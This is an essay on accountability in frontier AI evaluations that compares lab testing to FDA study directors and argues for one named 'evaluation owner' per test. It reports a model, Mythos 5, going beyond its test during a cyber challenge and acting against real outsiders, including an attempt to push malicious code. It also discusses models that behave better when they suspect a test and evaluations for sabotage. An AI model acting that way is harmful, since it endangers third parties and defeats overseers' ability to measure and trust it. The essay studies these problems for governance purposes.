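Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

An auditor with access to the company's records could ask who accepted a score and whether anyone had written down the reason. Asking would be useful even if nobody had accepted it, because the company would then have to explain the gap to an outsider. But like the yearly outside review at Anthropic, the audit may come many months after a test, and it would not put anyone in charge of the test.

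### What a regulator could ask

The FDA's section on the study director, 21 CFR 58.33, differs from the AI texts both in who has the duty and in what the duty covers:

| Text | Who has the duty | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 58.33 | One study director | One study |
| EU Code of Practice | The company, which assigns risks to executives | The company's framework and each model |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Its framework, each new model and serious incidents |
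| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, which also names contacts for inquiries | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | Includes a yearly audit from 2028 |

If the preservative report left out two rats, an FDA inspector could ask the study director why, and she couldn't answer that someone else was responsible for the decision.

Suppose an official learns that a developer ran its virology tasks 50 times and reported only 40 of the runs. The European Commission can demand the records and ask the company who did the work, and an American attorney general can use subpoenas. The company might truthfully name six people: those who wrote the tasks, ran the model, graded the answers, removed the ten runs, drafted the system card and approved it. Each could explain one step, but the EU, California and New York texts do not require any of them to have accepted responsibility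 for the score.

The difference in punishment is smaller, because the FDA also acts mainly against laboratories rather than study directors. But the AI laws do not require any one person to be able to explain the whole test.

A developer could voluntarily commit in its published framework to having one scientist sign each evaluation. Releasing a model without those signatures would then violate the framework, and therefore SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The developer could also withdraw the commitment, because both laws let it change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

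## Who answers when an outside body runs the evaluation?

When the preservative's manufacturer sends its rat study to a contract laboratory, the study director works at the laboratory and signs the report, and the manufacturer must pass that report on unaltered. Outside testing of AI models starts with much the same division of work. The developer supplies the model, sometimes before release, and may let the testers switch off its safeguards or read the reasoning it writes out as it works. The outside body designs and runs the tests. But readers often learn the results from the developer's own system card. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, has sections on testing by Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), but OpenAI draws the overall conclusions.

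The developer can also decide whether an outside body tests the model at all. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. A pesticide company can choose its laboratory, but it can't skip a study that the authorities require.

### Who puts their name to the results

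AISI names the researchers on its technical reports. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, written by five of them (Souly, Kirk and colleagues), tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case. One of the models was a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, which AISI tested as part of a continuing collaboration with Anthropic.

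A reader who doubts the result has five people to ask, which is better than having only a spokesperson. But a list of authors only records who contributed, so any of the five could truthfully answer that a colleague handled the part in question.

METR, by contrast, published its review of one of Anthropic's Risk Reports under its own name alone. METR had more control over its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the danger that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm there. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR said that they "had no editorial control" and that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing they had redacted was important to its conclusions.

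That statement is useful because it puts METR's reputation behind material that readers can't see. METR also gathered much of the evidence itself and stated the overall conclusion. Whoever led the exercise probably had a role closer to a study director's than anyone who contributes a section to a system card.

### METR reviews an Anthropic Risk Report

In the spring METR took on a narrower job, checking the argument for a claim in Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had already let METR read unredacted versions of two reports on sabotage for its reviews, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

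Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy for the results to rule anything out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 40 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

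Five of the 16 participants at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR objected in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR added that following up only with the people who gave worrying answers could bias the results. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

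METR did part of QA's job here when it compared a statement in the report with the records behind it and found that they did not match. It also judged the reasoning, which QA does not do. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. METR was confident that the risk was very low because of its tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating any dangerous field of research.

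The conclusion was probably right, but the evidence for it was spread over two organisations. METR answered for its opinion of Anthropic's argument, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) had approved the Risk Report. Neither reviewing the argument nor approving the report required anyone to answer for the survey. A study director would have had to explain why the 50 percent option was chosen and why a missing answer counted as a no, but it remains unclear who made either decision.

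METR handled the corrections well. It expected Anthropic to fix the sentence about the survey, so it wrote one review of the report as received and another that assumed the changes. It published both on 8 May and recommended the original (METR, 2026). An appendix to the second review lists the criticisms METR dropped from it, so readers of either version can learn about the miscounted answer. The FDA's 2016 proposal on scientists' amended reports had a similar aim.

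The terms of the review were less satisfactory, because a mutual nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic redact sensitive information and veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and if it had, METR could have disclosed that. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if it never appeared. Still, a GLP sponsor should not have a veto. The OECD expects a deadline for the sponsor's comments, after which the study director issues the report without them. METR wants to limit future publication checks to redactions.

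### Anthropic's terms for future reviews

The July version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now gives its reviewers more freedom, at least on paper. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't have a relative, partner or housemate who works there. Anthropic also rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. Many contract laboratories would fail a similar test because they depend on fees from the companies whose products they test.

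The policy is weaker on when a review has to happen. Anthropic must arrange one only if the Risk Report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge the conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. If it wrongly decided that a model hadn't, the policy wouldn't require the review that might have caught the mistake.

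The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review in other cases. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not asked for one for the August 2026 report, and thought it should next time.

Outside reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the RSO have already approved the report. Anthropic hopes to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the trust conduct theirs, which would at least let both bodies read the criticism first.

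Anthropic can also divide a report among several reviewers according to their expertise. This makes sense, because METR did not examine the chemical and biological weapons sections of February's report and said it lacked expertise in those fields. But suppose a biologist accepts the weapons section because she assumes the model's safeguards work, while a security specialist finds the safeguards weak and doesn't know how heavily the biologist relied on them. Both could publish accurate reviews, but Anthropic's terms do not include a lead reviewer who must combine their findings.

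### AISI's test in July

In late July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models. In nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, the model acted against real people or organisations outside the test. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project. A project maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, is frank about how the institute had set up the test:

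| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who allowed internet access? | AISI, deliberately, so that the models could download tools |
| Who switched off the developers' cyber safeguards? | AISI, which can do this as a trusted testing partner |
| Who wrote the task? | AISI. It did not tell the models to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs an error made the task look impossible by permitted means. |
| Who was watching? | AISI's security team, through its general monitoring. AISI had no system built to watch the evaluation as it ran. |
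| Who told the people affected? | AISI, working with GitHub, the site that hosted the project |

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and the security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July. The team running the evaluation started reading the records within minutes, and AISI stopped every run within an hour.

AISI accepted that its own choices had helped cause the incident. With earlier models it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk, and it admitted that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. AISI did not identify who had made the original judgement or who was responsible for reconsidering it when a more capable model arrived.

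Somebody may have had that job inside AISI. If so, naming them publicly might mainly have exposed one employee to blame for what AISI called common practice in the field. But by AISI's account, the institute was slow to revisit an old decision, and a study director's signature is well suited to preventing that kind of lapse because she signs a new plan for each study. The plan for this test would have had to include internet access, and she would have had to accept it for Mythos 5 in particular. She might still have done so, since AISI had not expected a model to use the internet against real people.

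AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default. It is also introducing live monitoring and extra checks that the intended solution works. The internet access rule would be stronger if one person had to write each justification and answer for it afterwards.

Anthropic found four other incidents in its own records, all in cybersecurity evaluations that a single outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but according to Anthropic, a configuration error connected the model to the open internet. A written justification would not have prevented these incidents, because nobody had decided to accept the risk. Someone needed to test the connection, and the developer and the partner could each have assumed that the other had done it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts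 to find four models* reports that Anthropic now makes partners meet certain requirements before they run unreleased models without safeguards. The OECD similarly advises GLP sponsors not to rely solely on a laboratory's assurances.

### The October reports

In its guarded first response to the AISI incident, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic said that it was investigating and called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents".

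On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. They had shared their findings during the work and agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group would see redacted copies. AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), lists six AISI researchers as authors. Anthropic credited its analysis to its Alignment team.

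The six researchers answer for the investigation, not for the July test. They examined only the model's alignment and left the test's security to AISI's other work. In a post the same day, AISI (2026) said that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. AISI thereby clearly accepted responsibility for containment, which rules out blaming the model for a badly secured test.

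Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines what the incident revealed about the alignment of the company's model. It also notes that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time. In effect, AISI took responsibility for the test environment and Anthropic investigated the model.

This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but the danger came from putting this model in that environment. AISI knew the network was open, and Anthropic, which had trained Mythos 5, was better placed to know how it tended to behave under pressure. In its August account, AISI does not mention asking Anthropic whether the model was safe to run under those conditions, or Anthropic offering a view. A person in charge of the whole test would have had a reason to ask.

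The same division limited what the investigators could learn. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5's conduct during the task often contradicted its answers to direct questions about whether such conduct was harmful. They suspected that its alignment training had carried over less well to long, difficult tasks, but checking this would have required detailed information about the training, which was outside the scope of their work. They disclosed this limit in their report, much as a study director may have to disclose that a sponsor withheld data about the test substance.

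Newer Claude models behaved better in the follow-up tests, but the two organisations disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives two possible explanations, improved training and a greater awareness of being tested. The AISI researchers thought awareness might explain part of the improvement in one recent model, Opus 5.5. If training explains the improvement, the newer models are probably safer in ordinary use too, but if awareness explains it, they may be safer only when they suspect a test.

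In a GLP study, the director would have to state a conclusion on a point like this, and readers could compare that conclusion with the specialists' signed reports. Neither AISI nor Anthropic has to reconcile its analysis with the other's. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which may help settle why the newer models did better. METR could also ask who at AISI was responsible for deciding to give Mythos 5 open internet access.

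## What would one accountable owner of an AI evaluation do?

An evaluation owner would be one named person who answers for one AI evaluation from its plan to its signed report. AISI's researchers put their names to the investigation of Mythos 5, but nobody outside the institute knows who accepted open internet access for the test itself. An evaluation owner would have had to accept that access in writing. None of the companies, laws and testing bodies described so far has publicly created such a post, so this section bases the role on the study director's duties. Published proposals support parts of it.

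### Proposals so far

The closest proposal is in *Frontier AI Auditing*, where Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for independent organisations to audit AI developers. They expect that a single organisation will often lack some of the necessary expertise. A lead auditor would then coordinate the specialists and "assume responsibility for the whole audit", including its scope, conclusions and reporting. In a footnote, they suggest that lead auditors might also sign their findings. They worry that an auditor could lead in name only while a subcontractor does all the real work, and they cite evidence that signatures improve financial audits. The evidence on signatures is more mixed than the footnote implies, since a Dutch signature rule had no clear effect.

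A lead auditor would examine a whole company, perhaps for years, while an evaluation owner would answer for a single test. Other proposals also assign responsibility for much more than one test. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have each developer name an officer responsible for its safety framework, much like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make the largest developers hire a licensed verification organisation. That organisation could subcontract parts of its assessment but would remain fully responsible for them, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary includes no requirement for an individual to sign.

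Two practical guides cover many of the tasks an owner would have. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that testers keep full logs, record problems and decide whether to repeat the affected runs. But it gives these tasks to "evaluators" in general. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. The checklist covers the graders, the model version and any notable disagreements about the results, but not who accepted the results.

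### What the owner signs for

The owner first signs the plan, before the test begins. The plan identifies the version of the model, the tasks, the grading method and the alarm line, which is the score at which the developer has promised to act. It also gives the rule for runs that fail for technical reasons. Before signing, she confirms, as a study director does, that she has enough people and equipment. Because of the breakout at OpenAI, she should also confirm that someone has checked the test's isolation, and she needs the power to delay the test until they have.

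The plan should describe the work that led up to it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends disclosing how many versions of the instructions researchers tried and which models they used in development. This matters more for AI evaluations than for rat studies, because a 90-day rat study takes another 90 days to repeat, while a developer could try fifteen sets of instructions in an afternoon and keep the one that makes the model look least dangerous.

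Her second signature goes on the final report and covers four things:

- **Conduct:** staff followed the plan and its amendments.
- **Data:** the report matches the logs and leaves out no valid run.
- **Interpretation:** the conclusion follows from the results, and the report gives its limits.
- **Exceptions:** the report lists every departure from the plan and how it affects the conclusion.

She does not sign for the release. The release approver has different work at each stage:

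| Stage | Evaluation owner | Release approver |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Writes and signs the plan | Explains what decision the result will inform, and accepts the alarm line |
| When something goes wrong | Judges the effect and decides on the correction | Learns of it, but does not choose the correction |
| When the score is in | Reports whether it crosses the line and how far to trust it | Decides what to do about it |
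| Before release | Specifies which version the result covers | Makes sure the released version matches, or orders another test |

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that testers identify the decision before they design the test, so the approver takes part at the start. Amazon's framework already has a similar division between teams. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the team that runs the evaluations reports any result above a critical threshold, and senior leaders make the "go/no-go decision". Amazon would only have to add a name to the team's report.

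A third person, the independent checker, does the work of QA.

### Three hundred biology tasks

In an invented example, a developer gives a new model 300 biology tasks, with an alarm line at 65 percent. Nobody can safely test whether an amateur could build a weapon with the model's help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that developers instead use easier tasks and set the line low enough to leave a safety buffer. A model can therefore reach the line before it becomes dangerous.

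The model passes 186 tasks, or 62 percent. The release team is relieved. Then an engineer notices that a database the model needed was offline for part of the night. The outage spoiled 24 runs, which the scoring program had counted as failures. Without them, the score is 186 of 276, or 67.4 percent, which is above the line.

Losses on this scale are realistic. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of AI agents on computer tasks, removed roughly 27 percent of its original runs because of technical failures before analysing how the agents failed. Some analyses in *From Evidence to Action* (2026) leave out runs that technical failures prevented from receiving a score, while another counts all such runs as unsuccessful. Only 11 of the 2,073 runs in that paper's additional experiments had no score, so the choice could hardly matter there, but it decides the result in the biology test.

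### Who decides about the 24 runs

The owner makes the decision, because the engineer knows about the database but not what the score is for, and the approver has a product to release. The decision is difficult because the plan had no rule for outages and she has already seen both scores. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, includes a question about whether testers set in advance their criteria for excluding tasks, and she would have to answer no.

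Someone still has to explain the analysis even when its rules were set in advance. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of what models leave out of medical answers, had registered a plan to exclude empty answers. Its main analysis instead scored GPT-5.2's empty answers as serious omissions and also averaged the scores differently, and the paper disclosed both changes. Under the registered method, five of the six models met the criterion and GPT-5.2 did not.

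The owner records the outage as a deviation, because nobody intended it. She then signs Amendment 1, which excludes from the main score any of the 300 runs in which the database was offline when the model needed it, whether the model passed or failed. Staff will repeat each of those tasks once, as a check, and will not repeat any valid run. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) gives a good example of this discipline. When one part of the experiment kept breaking down, the researcher committed to a stopping rule before the fifth attempt and recorded the result as missing when that attempt also failed.

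### What the checker verifies

The checker starts with the database's log, because the owner's list of 24 runs may be incomplete. Suppose the outage had affected 40 runs and the model had passed 16 of them without the database. Removing only the 24 failures would make the model look better at biology than it was.

He also reads the transcripts of the 24 runs, because a failed request doesn't prove that the database was offline. The model may have written the request badly. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) counts a tool that rejects a malformed request as working properly and attributes the mistake to the model. If 11 of the 24 failures were the model's own, the score would fall back below the line.

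| What the checker finds | Passes | Runs counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outage, so all 24 failures stand | 186 | 300 | 62.0% |
| The model caused 11 of the 24 failures | 186 | 287 | 64.8% |
| The outage affected 40 runs, including 16 passes | 170 | 260 | 65.4% |
| The outage affected exactly the 24 runs | 186 | 276 | 67.4% |

In the example, he confirms the last row, recalculates the score, and checks that the owner signed the amendment before staff repeated the tasks. The model passes 15 of the 24 repeated tasks, which would bring the total to 201 out of 300, or 67.0 percent. Nine passes would have been enough to reach the 65 percent line. Like a QA auditor, he doesn't decide whether that line was sensible or whether the tasks measure anything dangerous.

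The owner still has to account for chance. With 276 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval around a score of 67.4 percent runs from about 62 to 73 percent, so the model's true rate could still be below 65. But the interval around the original 62 percent reaches about 67.5, so that score never showed that the model was safely below the threshold. A more cautious plan would have required the developer to act whenever the top of the interval was above 65 percent. Both scores would have met that condition, so the argument about the outage would have mattered much less.

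### The signed statement

Her statement might read:

> I directed this evaluation of snapshot 7, with its safeguards off. The model passed 186 of 276 valid runs (67.4 percent; 95 percent interval 62 to 73), above the alarm line of 65 percent. I excluded 24 runs because a database was offline. The plan had no rule for this, and I set one in Amendment 1 after seeing the scores. Counting those runs as failures gives 62.0 percent. Replacing them with one repeat of each task gives 67.0 percent. The independent checker confirmed which runs the outage affected. I accept responsibility for the conduct of the evaluation, the accuracy of the data and this interpretation. The result does not show that the model could help someone make a weapon, and it does not cover later versions.

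The release approver may still release the model, for example because he thinks its safeguards are strong enough. But he has to give his reason, and he can't report that the model scored 62 percent.

This case is easy in one respect: the correction made the model look more dangerous, so nobody will suspect the owner of helping the release. Suppose instead that the model had passed 200 tasks, or 66.7 percent, and staff then found that it could see the answers in 24 of the runs it passed. Removing those runs would give 176 out of 276, or 63.8 percent, just below the line. The correction might be equally justified, but people who want to release a model have a reason to look harder for errors in a bad result than in a good one. The best protection is to have the checker examine all 300 runs in both cases.

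### A model that changes after the test

The manufacturer can check that the preservative it sells is the same substance that was tested in the rat study, but an AI model may change within days of its test. Even if the model itself stays the same, the developer may give it a new tool, relax a filter or alter its standing instructions, a version of the problem that Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. The model's biology score might be much higher with a better database.

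Changes can also make a model look safer in a test than it is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that technical faults or cost-saving settings can weaken the model that testers receive. It advises testers to record the exact version, the provider and the settings, and to investigate large differences from other published scores.

The owner can therefore sign only for a particular version in a particular set-up. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should state the conditions they depend on and lapse when those conditions change. The same approach would suit a single evaluation, but someone would have to tell the owner about each change, and developers would need to agree on how large a change requires a new test. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this. GLP's procedure for correcting a finished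 report is of limited help, because a new tool makes the old report less relevant rather than wrong.

### A model that suspects a test

Pathologists broadly agree on what liver damage looks like, though one may be unsure about a particular slide. Testers agree less on what counts as deception or sabotage by an AI model. The International Network's guide leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave, and suggests that later guidance may cover them.

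An owner can reduce the problem by fixing the grading instructions and the version of the grading model beforehand, and by deciding in advance what to do when graders disagree. She can't do much about a model that suspects a test. Suppose a model sabotages its user's work in 6 of 1,000 simulated situations, and in 300 others it remarks that the situation may be a test. She has to decide whether to report a rate of 0.6 percent or leave out the 300 runs and report about 0.9 percent. This resembles the decision about the database, but a log showed when the database was offline. She has no equally reliable record of when the model suspected a test, because it may suspect one without writing that down.

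The owner could honestly sign for what the model did in the 1,000 situations and how often it mentioned a test, but not for a claim that it rarely sabotages its users. GLP does not solve this problem, because it leaves the choice of what to measure to guidelines that others have agreed on. A signature might even do harm if readers took it to mean that the measurement was sound. The owner must be free to report that an evaluation was inconclusive, and the approver must not treat that as a pass.

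### Tests run by AI agents

Under GLP, the technician who weighs a rat is responsible for the quality of that record, and the study director is responsible for the whole study. If an AI agent writes the test, runs it and grades the answers, no person has the technician's responsibility for individual records. A company can replace the agent, but the agent can't lose a licence or its reputation, and it may not reliably explain why it marked an answer as harmless.

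*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested an agent that writes evaluation code. The agent failed in 15 of 40 attempts when it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 14 of 40 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models probably fail less often, so the type of failure is more informative than the rate. Nine of the 14 failures on Sonnet came from the same mismatch with a default setting in the testing software. An agent can repeat a mistaken assumption like this in every run, whereas a technician might misread a single label.

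The owner could treat the agent as a laboratory instrument and check that it suits the evaluation, as a study director must do for a computer system. She would have people grade a sample of the same answers and compare the results before relying on the agent for the rest. This works if the agent makes ordinary mistakes, but it is much less convincing if the agent might behave well on the sample and badly elsewhere, a risk that doesn't arise with a weighing scale. She would also have to limit the size of the evaluation to what people can check, or admit in her statement that nobody had read most of the transcripts.

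### One conclusion from many tests

A release decision may depend on dozens of evaluations. Giving each evaluation an owner would not make anyone responsible for the conclusion that the model is safe enough to release. Brundage and colleagues describe how an accurate finding about one part of a system can mislead people about the whole. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may still cause harm when other software links many of its actions together.

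Suppose the biology owner reports 67.4 percent, and the approver relies on a filter that blocks dangerous questions. The filter's owner reports that it stops 99 percent of them. An alignment owner reports that the model sometimes helps users get around restrictions. All three reports are accurate, but the filter may not have been tested with a model that was helping the user get past it. Someone has to notice this, just as someone had to connect the double dose with the blood levels in the preservative study.

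The developer would therefore need one more signatory, who answers for the overall argument. This person couldn't know every test well, but could read each owner's exceptions and check whether one team's assumption contradicts another team's result. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report what evidence would show their overall conclusion to be wrong, and whether they chose it in advance. It would be good for this signatory to write that. The OECD makes the sponsor responsible for a package of separate studies, which would leave the job with the company that wants to sell the product. For AI, it would be better if the signatory were not the person who approves the release.

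### Would the owner become a scapegoat?

A company could appoint an owner, deny her the logs and staff she needs, and blame her when something goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people with limited control over an automated system can be blamed for its failure. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the person absorbs the blame and so protects the system's reputation.

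One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early newspaper reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a key tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made it worse, but she objects to blaming them alone.

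If the database team never told an evaluation owner about outages, she would be in a similar position and would sign for the 62 percent figure in good faith. GLP partly addresses this objection by requiring staff to report deviations to the study director and management to supply resources.

GLP doesn't guarantee the director a budget or make managers listen to her, so the owner of an AI evaluation would need more protection. She should have direct access to the logs and the right to stop a test. Her report should include any important request that managers refused, such as two more days to repeat the spoiled runs. Any penalty she faces should depend on whether she took reasonable steps, as it does for senior managers in British banks. An early version of California's SB 1047 required a yearly certificate under penalty of perjury. That would be far too harsh for a scientist running one test,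 but the bill placed this duty on a senior executive, who could have paid for better testing.

### Could an employee resist a release date?

McCaslin and colleagues note that developers often produce their reports on aggressive commercial schedules and that teams review the tests under intense time pressure. An owner who finds the outage two days before a launch will know that her managers don't want it to delay the launch.

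GLP gives her a few defences. She signs only if she is satisfied that the report is complete and accurate, and nobody can sign it for her. If managers replace her, the records show it. The OECD also lets a laboratory issue interim results if they contain no claim by the study director that the work complies with GLP. An AI developer in a hurry could likewise give the approver the 62 percent, marked as unsigned. The approver could still go ahead, but would know that the owner had not accepted the figure.

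These defences work in GLP largely because a regulator expects a signed report before it considers the product. If no regulator is waiting for the report, an AI developer can release the model and finish the paperwork later. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that the companies building the models also decide what counts as passing, whereas Boeing would not be the only judge of whether its aircraft was ready to fly. An evaluation owner employed by the company wouldn't change that. She could make it harder to misreport a result, but only someone outside the company could stop a release its leaders were determined to make. ARI proposes government examiners and legal protection for whistleblowers, which would let her take her concerns outside the company if she refused to sign.

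### Would a committee judge better?

A committee would probably do better than a single owner on some questions. A statistician might notice that the outage could have affected successful runs too, and a biologist might know that the 24 lost tasks were unusually hard. The case for a committee is even stronger in alignment, where a single owner's idea of deception could decide the result.

The owner can get most of these benefits by consulting a panel, as the OECD advises a study director to consult other scientists about a deviation. If three of five advisers want to exclude the 24 runs and two don't, she decides, and her report gives both views. The report could also include a signed statement from each adviser, as GLP does with specialists' reports, so that the two dissenters could explain themselves in their own words. A panel and signed statements wouldn't stop an overconfident owner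 from overruling better-informed colleagues, but readers could see that she had.

None of this requires one person to approve the release. A committee can weigh a model's benefits against its risks without remembering details of the evaluation, such as what happened to a database in March.

### Would public names put staff at risk?

GLP does not resolve this objection, because it requires the report to name the study director. Few people have a reason to threaten the director of a preservative study, but more may have a reason to threaten someone who tests whether AI models can help with biological weapons.

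McCaslin and colleagues propose a way to handle dangerous technical details that could also work for names. The developer leaves the details out of the public report, gives them to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and publishes a statement from that body. The institute could confirm that a qualified person had signed the biology report and that it knew how to reach her, so officials could question her about the 24 runs. But the public could not compare her record across several models, and she would have less reputation at stake. For alignment tests the danger is usually smaller, and AISI already publishes its researchers' names.
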